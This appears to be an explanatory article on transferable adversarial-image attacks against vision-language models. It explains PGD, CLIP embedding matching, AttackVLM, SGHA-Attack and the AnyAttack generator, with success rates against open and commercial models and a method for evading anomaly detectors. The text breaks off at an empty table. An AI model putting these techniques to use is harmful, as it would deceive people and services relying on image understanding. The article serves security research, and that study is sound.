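# Transferable adversarial images against vision-language models, and what targeted attacks need in the way of labels and targets

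## How vision-language models read images, and how small changes mislead them

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and usually answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and extract information from screenshots. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly so that a model misreads it. For example, a person still sees a dog, but the model describes something else. To compute the alteration, an attacker normally needs access to the inner workings of some model. Some of these images also mislead models whose inner workings the attacker has never seen, which researchers call transfer. Transfer matters because many widely used VLMs run on their developers' servers, where an attacker cannot inspect them.

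Whether an image transfers depends a good deal on what two models have in common, so it helps to start with the parts.

### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA, an open VLM that Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), has a simple layout that many later models share. It uses a small connector to join two existing models: CLIP's image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers, and Vicuna, an open chat model.

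When a user uploads a photograph, the model's image encoder first cuts it into square patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, can classify images very well when given a sequence of patches instead of words. LLaVA's encoder, ViT-L/14, uses patches 14 pixels wide, so it divides an image 224 pixels square into 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in total. For each patch, the encoder produces an embedding, which is a list of numbers that reflects the patch and its surroundings. Similar content produces similar lists.

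The language model cannot use these lists directly, because its own lists for words have a different length and meaning, so the connector converts them. In the first LLaVA, the connector was a single matrix W, which multiplied each patch embedding Z to produce a "visual token" H = W·Z of the same length as a word embedding. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network instead, as *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026) describes. The language model receives the visual tokens alongside the user's question and produces its answer one token at a time, with each new token depending on both inputs and the answer so far.

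The language model receives only the encoder's embeddings of the picture. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), who trained 210 VLMs from 70 encoders and three language models for *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, also state that the encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model. An attacker who can push a dog's embeddings close to a cat's has therefore done most of what is needed to make the model mistake the dog for a cat, because the language model can't use the original pixels to correct the mistake.

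Liu, Li and colleagues trained LLaVA without changing its CLIP image encoder, so anyone who downloads the same encoder has an exact copy of the part of LLaVA that processes pixels. In the first stage of training, they adjusted only the connector, using about 595,000 captioned images. In the second, they adjusted the connector and the language model together, using 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about images.

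### How CLIP ties pictures to captions

Older image classifiers learn to choose from a fixed list of classes, often the 1,000 in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) replaced the list with ordinary text. They gathered 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet, and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on them.

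Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs. The image encoder embeds the N images, the text encoder embeds the N captions, and the program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. (Cosine similarity treats two lists of numbers as arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.) The result is an N × N grid of scores with the true pairs on the diagonal. Writing sᵢⱼ for the score of image i with caption j, the loss for image i is

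−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where τ is a scaling number that the model also learns. This loss is small only if the image's own caption outscores all the others in the batch. CLIP computes the same quantity for each caption against all the images and averages the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step pulled 32,768 true pairs together and pushed more than a billion false ones apart.

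The trained model can sort images into classes it wasn't trained to classify. It embeds the class names as text and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. In this way, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

Such encoders are the most common choice for VLMs because their embeddings already line up with language, according to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025). Reusing them also saves developers from repeating the training. Many later VLMs have moved to SigLIP, a Google DeepMind variant whose loss does not need to compare scores across the whole batch. LLaVA-Video uses it, and *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026) lists Kimi-2.5 among the open models that build on it. Two VLMs with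 "CLIP-type" encoders may therefore share the actual weights or only a training idea, and the attacker has an exact copy of the encoder only if the weights are shared.

### An adversarial image as an optimisation problem

Making an adversarial image resembles training a model, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels move. The attacker chooses a loss L, a number that measures how far the model's output is from some reference, and looks for a perturbation δ, the change to be added to the image x:

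maximise L(x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The attacker raises the loss L if it measures the distance from the correct answer, and lowers it if it measures the distance from an answer the attacker wants. For a VLM, the loss can compare embeddings instead of class labels, and attacks differ greatly in what they compare.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any colour value in an image may change. Each pixel has three such values, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets each value change by at most 16, about 6% of the range. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, follows common practice in using this budget, with steps of 1.6/255.

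The standard way to search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L) ).

For each pixel value, the gradient ∇L shows how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The attack keeps only the sign of each gradient value and moves every pixel value by the same step α in that direction. The projection Π then brings any value outside the permitted range back into it. The table shows one step for four invented pixel values, late in an attack that raises its loss.

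| Original value | Value before the step | Gradient | After adding or subtracting 1.6 | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120.0 | +0.03 | 121.6 | 121.6 |
| 64 | 48.0 | −0.002 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| 200 | 214.4 | −0.5 | 212.8 | 212.8 |
| 250 | 254.8 | +0.01 | 256.4 | 255.0 |

The second value had already changed by the full budget of 16, so the projection undoes the move. The fourth is still within its budget, but a pixel value can't exceed 255. The third moves by only 1.6, even though its gradient is 250 times as large as the second's, because the size of the gradient doesn't affect the step size.

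An ordinary image file cannot store a fractional value such as the 121.6 in the first row. Wang and colleagues point out that several studies test their attacks on such values, and recommend saving the picture as a PNG or JPG before testing, as a real attacker would have to.

PGD grew out of the fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced in 2014. That method computes the gradient once and uses the whole perturbation budget in a single step. PGD repeats small steps, which takes longer but finds much stronger perturbations. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images, the final losses were very close together, which suggested that the perturbations could not be made much stronger. They tested small networks on small images, so the result is evidence about gradient attacks in general but doesn't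 guarantee the same for VLMs.

### What the attacker can see

Computing ∇L requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them has white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can at most submit inputs and look at outputs. Such an attacker has two broad options.

A transfer attack does not require access to the victim model's weights. The attacker computes the adversarial image on a surrogate model, whose weights are openly available, and then tries it on the victim model. Attacking an ensemble of several surrogates at once with the same perturbation can help, because a change that misleads all of them may rely less on the quirks of any one.

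A query attack works on the victim model itself. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes one for VLMs. The attacker adds many small random perturbations to the image, submits each result, and measures how much closer each answer comes to the text the attacker wants. Averaging the perturbations, weighted by those changes, estimates the gradient that the attacker could not compute directly. The great advantage of this method is that it estimates the victim's own gradient, but every step takes many queries, which an operator may notice, charge for or block. A transfer attack sends the victim nothing until the image is finished. It is also fast, taking Zhao and colleagues less than a second per image on each of the five surrogates they timed. But they note that its success depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and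 victim are. They got their best results by combining the two attacks, starting the queries from a transferred image.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a 2017 contest, explains that an attacker can also use queries to train a copy of the victim model and then attack the copy.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim makes any error, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives the answer the attacker chose.

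### Transfer between classifiers since 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the first adversarial images for deep image classifiers. They searched for the smallest perturbation that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label, and got AlexNet, then the best-known image classifier, to label a series of ordinary pictures "ostrich". On handwritten digits, images made against one small network caused 20.3% errors in a second, and images made against the second caused 6.6% errors in the first. These rates are modest, but larger random noise caused no errors in either network. Adversarial images also transferred when the second network had trained on entirely different examples.

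Szegedy and colleagues aimed at a particular label when making their images, but in the transfer test they counted any misclassification as a success. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured the two outcomes separately, using 100 photographs and five ImageNet classifiers. When they made images on one network, the other networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of the untargeted images but gave the intended label for at most 4% of the targeted ones. Some gap is expected, since 999 of the 1,000 labels count as errors and only one counts as the target. Larger perturbations did not improve targeted transfer.

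Targeted attacks transferred more often when the images were made on an ensemble of networks. Liu, Chen and colleagues attacked four of their five networks together and tested the images on the fifth, which gave the intended label for between 11% and 46% of them, depending on which network was held out. They then submitted images to Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier about which they knew almost nothing. By their own subjective judgement, 18% of the targeted images made on an ensemble received a label close to the intended one, against 2% of those made on a single network. These early images were rather heavily altered. The typical (root-mean-square) change in the ensemble experiments was about 30 on the 0–255 scale, more than a budget of 16 would allow.

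The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues tested attacks on 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, usually using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Attacks that succeed on the surrogate often fail on other models. The plain iterated sign method, essentially the PGD step above, fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time but seven other undefended classifiers only 7.5% to 36.5% of the time. Most of the progress since then has come from keeping the perturbation from fitting the surrogate too closely, for instance by shuffling, warping or restyling the image before each gradient calculation. The review ran five attacks of this kind in both untargeted and targeted form. The table gives their success rates in percent, first as the review's averages over 13 models, which include the surrogate and five defences, and then as averages over the seven undefended classifiers.

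| Attack | Untargeted, 13 models | Targeted, 13 models | Untargeted, 7 victims | Targeted, 7 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 91.2 | 37.7 | 96.5 | 23.7 |
| L2T | 76.4 | 56.6 | 85.5 | 77.6 |
| DeCoWA | 74.4 | 23.8 | 81.8 | 25.9 |
| BSR | 74.0 | 23.6 | 84.5 | 27.0 |
| STM | 73.0 | 17.6 | 79.3 | 15.1 |

The old finding holds for all five, even though the targeted runs had 300 steps and the untargeted ones 10. But the gap between untargeted and targeted success rates varies enormously. For L2T, which searches for the best combination of transformations at each step, the gap nearly disappears on undefended classifiers. Most of its remaining gap comes from the defences. Against a classifier trained to resist adversarial images, L2T scored 48.6% untargeted and 0.2% targeted. Very weak untargeted attacks also score about 40% on that classifier, presumably because it gets many of the pictures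 wrong without any attack, so even this difference is probably exaggerated.

Attacking an ensemble of several models at once looks less like a general remedy than it did in 2016. Wang and colleagues used simple averaging to attack four convolutional networks, an older design than the vision transformer. When they tried the resulting images on four transformer-based models, less than 1% received the intended label.

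All of these are ImageNet classifiers, which share a list of 1,000 labels, so in a targeted attack the attacker can choose a wrong label from that list as the target. A VLM answers in open text, so the attacker has to specify the wrong answer in some other way.

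## What a targeted attack has to be given: a label, a caption or a target image

An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer from a model can specify it as a class, a caption or a picture. With x for the image and δ for the perturbation as before, write f for the surrogate's image encoder and g for its text encoder. Within a given perturbation budget, the attacker then maximises one of these quantities:

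- the probability that a classifier assigns to the chosen class c when it sees x + δ;
- cos( f(x + δ), g(t) ), the similarity between the image's embedding and that of a chosen caption t;
- cos( f(x + δ), f(p) ), the similarity between the image's embedding and that of a target image p.

All of these attacks need a surrogate model trained on material that people supplied. PGD needs no further training, because the attacker computes each adversarial image separately. Some attackers instead train a generator, a network that turns any picture into an adversarial one in a single pass. This makes each attack faster, but someone may also have to supply labels to train the generator.

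| Target stated as | Needed to train the surrogate | Needed to train a generator, if the attacker uses one | Needed to aim the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class label | Photographs that annotators sorted into classes | Images, plus the list of classes it should cover | A class from that list |
| Caption | Images with captions, usually from the web | Images, plus text describing the targets | A sentence, which the attacker can make up |
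| Target image | Whatever trained the image encoder; for CLIP, captioned images | Images, some of which serve as targets | A picture, which the attacker finds or generates |

### A fixed list of classes against open-ended text

A class label can at best make a VLM name the wrong object. Zhao and colleagues wanted MiniGPT-4, an open VLM, to give answers such as "A teen riding a skateboard next to some stairs." No ImageNet class describes such a scene, and a list of classes that did would need an entry for every scene an attacker might want to fake.

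The list also limits what a generator can learn to target. Early generators each targeted a single class, according to *Dual-Flow* (2025), so covering more classes meant training more models. Later ones take the class, or a text embedding of its name, as an extra input. *Once a MAN* (2019) introduced a generator that can target every category in a dataset after one training run. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang et al., 2021) also fed the class to the generator, but needed 20 generators of 50 classes each to cover ImageNet. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) note in *Any Target Can be Offense* that success rates fall as one generator takes on more classes.

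Sun and colleagues also trained generators on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on target classes missing from the training. The design by Yang et al., which receives a label, produced the intended class at most 0.15% of the time on any of the eight models tested, about what chance would give with 1,000 classes. Sun and colleagues' own generator receives a picture of the target object and learns to match its embedding. It succeeded with 5.5% to 12.8% of images, depending on the surrogate, averaged over the seven other models. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of visual information in a label, which means a generator can only memorise what each label stands for. Their success rates on CLIP were much lower, between 2.3% and 4.5%, so replacing the label with a picture helped much more with unseen targets than with transfer.

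Relying on class labels may also hurt transfer directly. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* that class boundaries differ between models, so an attack that pushes an image just across one model's boundary may not cross another's. They trained a generator to make perturbed images resemble images of the target class as a group. When they used VGG19 as the surrogate, a WideResNet victim gave 32.6% of their images the intended label, about 16 times the rate for attacks computed image by image.

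### Whether targeted attacks depend on labels

Traditional targeted attacks need a target, but not always a label. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) write in *AnyAttack* that these attacks "require specific targets and labels", but one of the objectives they compare is matching a target image, and its formula contains no label.

Label-free targeting is not new either. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues that alters an image so that its embedding inside a classifier resembles another picture's. The attacker supplies the second picture and chooses which layer to match. The classifier has to put the two pictures in different classes, but nobody has to name those classes. When Sabour and colleagues converted the altered embeddings back into pictures, the results looked like the target images.

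Targeted attacks can still use labels indirectly. Naseer and colleagues describe their method as independent of labels, but it needs a collection of images of the target class, which someone has to sort first. Sun and colleagues chose their training targets from labelled ImageNet classes, although their loss compares only embeddings. CLIP, the usual surrogate for attacks on VLMs, was trained on images with captions.

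A target caption doesn't describe any image the attacker owns, and the attacker can invent one with almost no effort. But every one of these attacks requires the attacker to choose a wrong answer and supply it in a form that the surrogate can embed. AnyAttack's generator learns from unlabelled images, but it still needs a target image whenever someone uses it.

### AttackVLM: the caption against the picture

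In 2023, Zhao and colleagues compared captions and images as targets in an experiment that later papers call AttackVLM. They named caption matching MF-it, for matching image-text features, and image matching MF-ii. They gave each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs a random, unrelated caption from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For image matching, they generated a target image from each caption with Stable Diffusion. Both attacks ran 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

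The first test was on the surrogates themselves. With CLIP ViT-B/32, the clean photographs had an average similarity of 0.142 to their target captions. Image matching raised this to 0.302 and caption matching to 0.570. Part of caption matching's lead comes from maximising this score directly. Comparing both attacks with the pictures that Stable Diffusion drew from the captions is more informative. Those pictures scored only 0.313, so image matching had gone nearly as far as its target allowed, while caption matching had produced images that scored far higher than an actual picture of the scene.

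In the second test, Zhao and colleagues asked six VLMs what the image contained and used CLIP's text encoders to measure how similar each answer was to the target caption. The table gives averages over five text encoders. Two unrelated sentences score about 0.4, so the clean column is the baseline.

| Victim | Clean image | Caption matching | Image matching | Image matching, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
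| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

Image matching beat caption matching on all six models, despite its lower score on the surrogate, but the size of its lead varied a great deal. On LLaVA and Img2Prompt, neither attack did much better than a clean photograph. The large gap on BLIP may be unreliable, because the published caption-matching scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical to three decimals for all five encoders, which looks like a copying error. On UniDiffuser, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, image matching led by between 0.04 and 0.08. These results are decent evidence that image matching transfers better than caption matching, though not that it transfers well.

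The last column adds Zhao and colleagues' query attack, MF-tt (matching text-text features). It maximises cos( g(answer), g(t) ) for the victim's actual answer, using 100 queries per gradient estimate. The attacker needs only a caption, a text encoder and a victim that will answer hundreds of questions. The attack helped most where transfer had failed, raising Img2Prompt's score from 0.476 to 0.791. The comparison somewhat favours MF-tt, since the attack optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures.

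An attacker who has a target caption but cannot find a photograph that fits it can generate an image with Stable Diffusion. The attack uses only the finished image, so it needs no access to the generator's weights, and a paid service such as Midjourney also works. Zhao and colleagues report that real MS-COCO photographs worked about as well as generated images as targets.

### Why the better match transferred worse

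Zhao and colleagues had expected trouble with captions. They cite earlier research suggesting that models like CLIP may treat a sentence as a bag of words, largely ignoring how the words relate, which would make similarity between images and text an unreliable guide. After seeing the results, they suggested that caption matching overfits by exploiting quirks in how the surrogate matches images to text, which other models don't share. They didn't test this explanation.

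The figure of 0.570 makes the explanation plausible. CLIP was trained only to rank captions against each other, and the resulting similarities for real pictures are around 0.3. An image at 0.570 therefore has an embedding in a region that contains few or no real pictures. Nothing in particular would make another model's encoder place that image near the same caption, and a VLM's connector and language model were trained on embeddings of real pictures. Image matching instead targets the embedding of an ordinary picture, which any competent VLM should be able to describe.

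Some later evidence fits this account. In *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran four standard anomaly detectors on the embeddings of caption-matched adversarial images, with 100 embeddings for reference. On average, the adversarial images ranked within about the most anomalous 1%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues made these images with the caption-matching attack from *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023), a paper that recommends captions as targets partly because a picture of the target may not exist.

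But the same study found that caption matching worked better than image matching, the reverse of Zhao and colleagues' ranking. It tested attacks on three encoders, ImageBind, LanguageBind and One-PEACE, which embed images, text and other kinds of data in a shared space. In a classification test, caption matching succeeded 93.2% of the time and image matching 37.3%. In a search test, where the adversarial image had to be the top result for a text query, caption matching succeeded 46.5% of the time and image matching 0%.

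The two papers disagree less than it seems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues computed their attacks on the same encoders they tested, so the attacks didn't have to transfer. In their tests, an image also scores higher the closer it is to text. In the search test, an adversarial image competes with real pictures of the thing searched for. An image made to match a picture can at best resemble one of them, whereas an image made to match a caption can outscore them all. So captions are the better target for fooling a search engine whose encoder the attacker has, while pictures were the better target for making an unfamiliar VLM describe the wrong thing.

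### Aiming at a concept instead of one caption

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on another weakness of caption matching. An image made to match "A photo of an elephant" ranks first in a search for that caption but much lower in a search for "A walking elephant". An attacker who plants a picture in a shop's catalogue may know that customers will search for handbags, but can't know how they will word their searches. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call success across different wordings "generalisability", to distinguish it from transfer between models.

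They give a short argument for why one caption is not enough. Let v be the adversarial image's embedding, z₀ the embedding of the caption used in the attack, and μ the average embedding of all the wordings that a user might choose. Each individual embedding has length 1. If the attack reaches a similarity of at least 1 − η with its own caption, then v lies within √(2η) of z₀, and its average similarity to the other wordings is at most

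z₀ · μ + √(2η).

If the attacker picked the caption at random from the possible wordings, the first term is on average 1 − V, where V is the variance of their embeddings. The more the wordings differ, the less a perfect match with one of them helps. However, the bound only restricts attacks that match their caption almost perfectly. At AttackVLM's score of 0.570, η is 0.43 and √(2η) is 0.93, so the bound permits nearly any result.

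Their remedy, Proxy Targeted Attack, maximises the average similarity to many captions at once:

(1/N) Σⱼ cos( f(x + δ), g(tⱼ) ).

The many-caption attack used 50 captions for search and 10 for classification. An optional second term pulls the image's embedding towards those of real pictures of the concept, to get past anomaly detectors. Without that term, average success in the search test rose from 46.5% to 77.7%. With "boat" as the only known keyword, it rose from 12.5% to 69.9% on ImageBind. Choosing a single caption more carefully helped much less. In a test on three common concepts, caption matching succeeded 14.1% of the time with a random caption and 18.1% with the most central of 5,000, while the many-caption attack reached 49.0%.

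The attacker has to know the concept and have a few dozen sentences about it. In the search experiments, these were human-written captions from the same dataset as the test queries, which favours the attacker. When the captions came from a different dataset, success fell from 55.8% to 43.6%, still far above the 4.4% for a single caption. The classification experiments used prompt templates and descriptions written by a language model, so the captions need not come from people.

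Targeting many captions instead of one also improved transfer slightly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues made images on one encoder and tested them on another, for 12 pairings of four encoders. The test encoders assigned the intended ImageNet class to 25% to 35% of single-caption images and 31% to 44% of many-caption images, and the rate rose in every pairing. These encoders chose among class names, so the results don't show what a full VLM would answer.

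### Back to text: SGHA-Attack

AnyAttack was designed to work without text guidance. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) reintroduced it in *SGHA-Attack*. They attribute the poor transfer of earlier attacks to relying on a single target and comparing embeddings only at the encoder's last layer.

The attack starts from a caption. A text-to-image model draws a pool of pictures from it, and the attack keeps the five with the highest CLIP similarity to the caption. It then optimises a sum of four terms. The first is plain caption matching. The second matches the image to a weighted average of the five pictures. The weights, meant to favour the most relevant pictures, are nearly equal with the published settings, where a picture whose similarity to the caption is 0.1 higher gets only about 2% more weight. The third term also matches the five pictures, but at three intermediate layers (7, 9 and 11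 in ViT-B/32). The fourth compares the image with the caption at those same layers, using CLIP's own conversions to put both in a common space. The attack uses no class labels and trains no generator. It takes 6.6 seconds per image, against 2.5 for plain caption matching.

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random MS-COCO captions and a budget of 8/255. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the target. They also removed terms to see which mattered. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched.

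| Guidance | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption, last layer only (MF-it) | 48.2 | 70.6 | 27.6 |
| One picture, last layer only (MF-ii) | 72.1 | 82.8 | 61.0 |
| Caption, last and intermediate layers | 78.2 | 83.3 | 62.6 |
| Caption and five pictures, last layer only | 83.2 | 83.3 | 66.1 |
| Caption at the last layer, five pictures at intermediate layers | 84.9 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
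| All four terms | 89.4 | 94.7 | 96.4 |

Image matching again beats caption matching when both use only the last layer, which supports Zhao and colleagues' finding with a different measure of success. But the attack in the third row uses only the caption and does slightly better than a target picture on all three models, which complicates their explanation. Captions seem to be poor targets only when they are fitted at the last layer alone, where the encoder can reach a high similarity without its earlier layers representing the target. Pictures matched at intermediate layers still add the most, especially on LLaVA.

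These success rates are far above those in the original experiment, where neither attack had much effect on LLaVA. A likely reason is the choice of surrogate. Wang, Luo and colleagues list settings for surrogates of three sizes, ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-G, which are the sizes of the image encoders in UniDiffuser, LLaVA and BLIP-2. They seem to have computed each attack on an encoder of the same type as the victim's, possibly with the same weights. If so, the attack still had to work through the connector and the language model, but it didn't have to transfer to a different type of encoder, which makes transfer much easier.

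In their other tests, image matching also did much worse than the full attack. Its success rate fell from 61.0% to 15.6% on LLaVA-NeXT, which has a higher-resolution version of LLaVA's encoder and a different language model, while the full attack still reached 73.4%. On GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, commercial models with undisclosed encoders, image matching never produced the target in 100 attempts per model, even with a budget of 16/255. At that budget, the full attack succeeded 79%, 67% and 26% of the time. For these tests, it used three CLIP encoders together and built on M-Attack, an earlier method that randomly crops and resizes the image during the attack. M-Attack alone succeeded 47%, 45% and 7% of the time.

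Zhang, Ye and colleagues repeated both AttackVLM attacks, image matching and caption matching, with CLIP ViT-B/32 as the only surrogate and a budget of 16/255. They tested the resulting images on CLIP ViT-B/16, a similar model with smaller patches. A correct caption of the target picture ranked first for 0.4% of the images made by image matching and 0.2% of those made by caption matching.

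## Training an attack without labels: AnyAttack

AttackVLM runs 100 steps of PGD for each pair of image and target. AnyAttack, which Zhang, Ye and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, replaces this with one long training run for a generator. Training used the images but not the captions from LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images. The trained generator turns any target image into a perturbation in a single pass.

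AnyAttack trains without target labels so that it can use almost any picture on the web. Training that needs labels is limited to labelled collections such as ImageNet, and the paper argues that a generator trained on ImageNet is unlikely to produce effective noise for VLMs.

### Turning one picture into noise for another

Suppose a training batch contains three photographs, of a dog, a car and a boat. One training step goes like this:

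1. CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder turns each photograph into an embedding of 512 numbers. The encoder's weights never change.
2. A second network, the decoder, turns each embedding into a perturbation the size of a picture, with no value larger than 16/255.
3. The program adds each perturbation to a different photograph. The dog's perturbation might go onto the car, the car's onto the boat and the boat's onto the dog.
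4. The encoder embeds the three altered photographs.
5. A loss compares these embeddings with those of the three originals. Its gradient passes back through the encoder to the decoder, whose weights change so that the car carrying the dog's perturbation looks more like the dog to CLIP.

The photographs need no labels. The decoder learns to reproduce each photograph's own embedding, which is why Zhang and colleagues call the method self-supervised.

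The decoder never receives the photograph to be altered, so an attacker can compute the dog's perturbation once and add it to any number of photographs. The 2024 generator by Sun and colleagues also takes a picture as its target, but it injects the target's features into its processing of the photograph to be altered, so it makes a new perturbation for each photograph. AnyAttack's approach takes less computation, but it can't tailor the perturbation to the photograph.

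### The contrastive loss and the shuffled batch

Write zᵢ for the embedding of original image i, and aᵢ for the embedding of the altered picture that carries its perturbation. All embeddings have length 1, so the product zᵢ·aᵢ is their cosine similarity. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(zᵢ·aᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·aⱼ/τ) ]

and the program averages it over the batch. This is CLIP's loss with altered pictures in place of captions. It is small only if the dog is more similar to the picture carrying its perturbation than to any other altered picture.

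One of those other pictures is the dog photograph carrying the boat's perturbation. A person still sees a dog in it, and at the start of training CLIP also encodes it as a dog. To lower the loss, the decoder has to make the boat's perturbation hide the dog from CLIP as well as suggest a boat. Because the carriers come from the same batch, every image gets a difficult wrong answer without extra work.

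Zhang and colleagues repeat the shuffle five times per step, which they call K-augmentation (K = 5). Each shuffle reorders the carrier photographs but not the perturbations, so each perturbation is paired with several carriers. They worried that a decoder trained on a small fixed set of carriers would learn to work only on those. The repetition is also efficient, because the decoder computes each perturbation once and the training step uses it five times.

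The temperature τ controls how much the loss cares about close calls. The table gives the loss for the dog in three invented situations.

| Situation | Similarity to the right picture | Similarity to the two wrong ones | Loss at τ = 1 | Loss at τ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations have little effect | 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.1 | 1.316 | 8.57 |
| Right picture narrowly ahead | 0.8 | 0.75 and 0.1 | 0.895 | 0.40 |
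| Right picture clearly ahead | 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.716 | 0.0002 |

For the last row at τ = 1, the three exponentials are 2.226, 1.221 and 1.105. The right picture's share of their sum is 0.489, so the loss is −log 0.489 = 0.716. At τ = 0.07, dividing by τ widens the gap between the first two similarities from 0.6 to 8.6 before exponentiation. The right picture then has 99.98% of the sum, and the loss is about 0.0002.

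The same three similarities therefore give a middling loss at τ = 1 and a loss near zero at τ = 0.07. At τ = 1, even a perfect match with both wrong pictures at right angles would have a loss of 0.551. Training would keep pushing the decoder to improve images that already work, and the loss would be only slightly higher for a narrow lead than for a clear one. At τ = 0.07, nearly all of the loss comes from images that are almost as similar to a wrong picture as to the right one, so training concentrates on those.

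A low temperature from the beginning would have its own trouble. An untrained decoder leaves almost every image in the situation of the first row, where the loss at 0.07 is enormous and nearly all of it comes from one wrong picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore start at τ = 1 and lower it gradually, to help early learning:

τ(t) = τ₀ (τ_final/τ₀)^(t/T), with τ₀ = 1, τ_final = 0.07 and T = 10,000 steps.

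Halfway through this schedule, the temperature is 0.26. The full training ran for 520,000 steps, so the warm phase took up less than 2% of it.

At 600 images per step on each of three A100 GPUs, those steps processed about 936 million images, counting repeats, which is more than two passes through LAION-400M. Zhang and colleagues believe they were the first to train a generator of targeted perturbations on so large a dataset.

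### Fine-tuning with two losses and two more surrogates

After this pretraining, Zhang and colleagues adapt the decoder to a smaller collection, such as MS-COCO, in 20 further passes. The carriers now come from a separate set of unrelated pictures. They tried two losses. The plain cosine loss only raises zᵢ·aᵢ, the similarity between each altered picture and its own target, with no wrong pictures to compare. The bidirectional loss averages two contrastive terms at a fixed temperature:

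½ ( −log [ exp(zᵢ·aᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·aⱼ/τ) ] − log [ exp(aᵢ·zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(aᵢ·zⱼ/τ) ] ).

The first term is the pretraining loss. The second is small when an altered picture is closer to its own target than to the other targets. Zhang and colleagues designed this bidirectional loss for search tasks, which match pictures to captions and captions to pictures, and in which confusing similar items lowers the score. They used the cosine loss for captioning, classification and their commercial test. That may have been the weaker choice. In *DarkLLM*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested the public decoder, tuned on MS-COCO, against GPT-4o and got 60% success with the bidirectional loss and 7% with the cosine loss.

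Fine-tuning can also use two auxiliary models as extra surrogates, and they matter a great deal. One is a ViT-B/16 trained from scratch on ImageNet, and the other is an EVA ViT-L/14, also trained on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues chose them because they differ from CLIP ViT-B/32, following the finding that a varied ensemble transfers better. Fine-tuning then minimizes the loss jointly in the embedding spaces of all three models.

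### Results on open models

The three baselines were AttackVLM and two attacks first designed for image classifiers, SU and SASD-WS. SU optimises the perturbation on crops of the image as well as on the whole image. Before attacking the surrogate, SASD-WS retrains it to give it a flatter loss, then rescales its weights so that a single model approximates an ensemble of pruned copies, according to the review by Wang and colleagues. In the review's tests, SASD-WS had the highest success rate of the ensemble attacks. Zhang and colleagues ran SU and SASD-WS with a loss that matches embeddings, in a cosine and a squared-error version.

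The search test used three CLIP models as victims. An adversarial image succeeds if a search with it returns the captions of its target picture, or if a search with those captions returns it. The table shows results on Flickr30K, another collection of captioned pictures. Each result is the average of six rates, which measure how often the right item appears in the top 1, 5 or 10 in each search direction. AnyAttack used the bidirectional loss.

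| CLIP victim | AttackVLM, image matching | Best baseline | AnyAttack, no auxiliary models | AnyAttack, with auxiliary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
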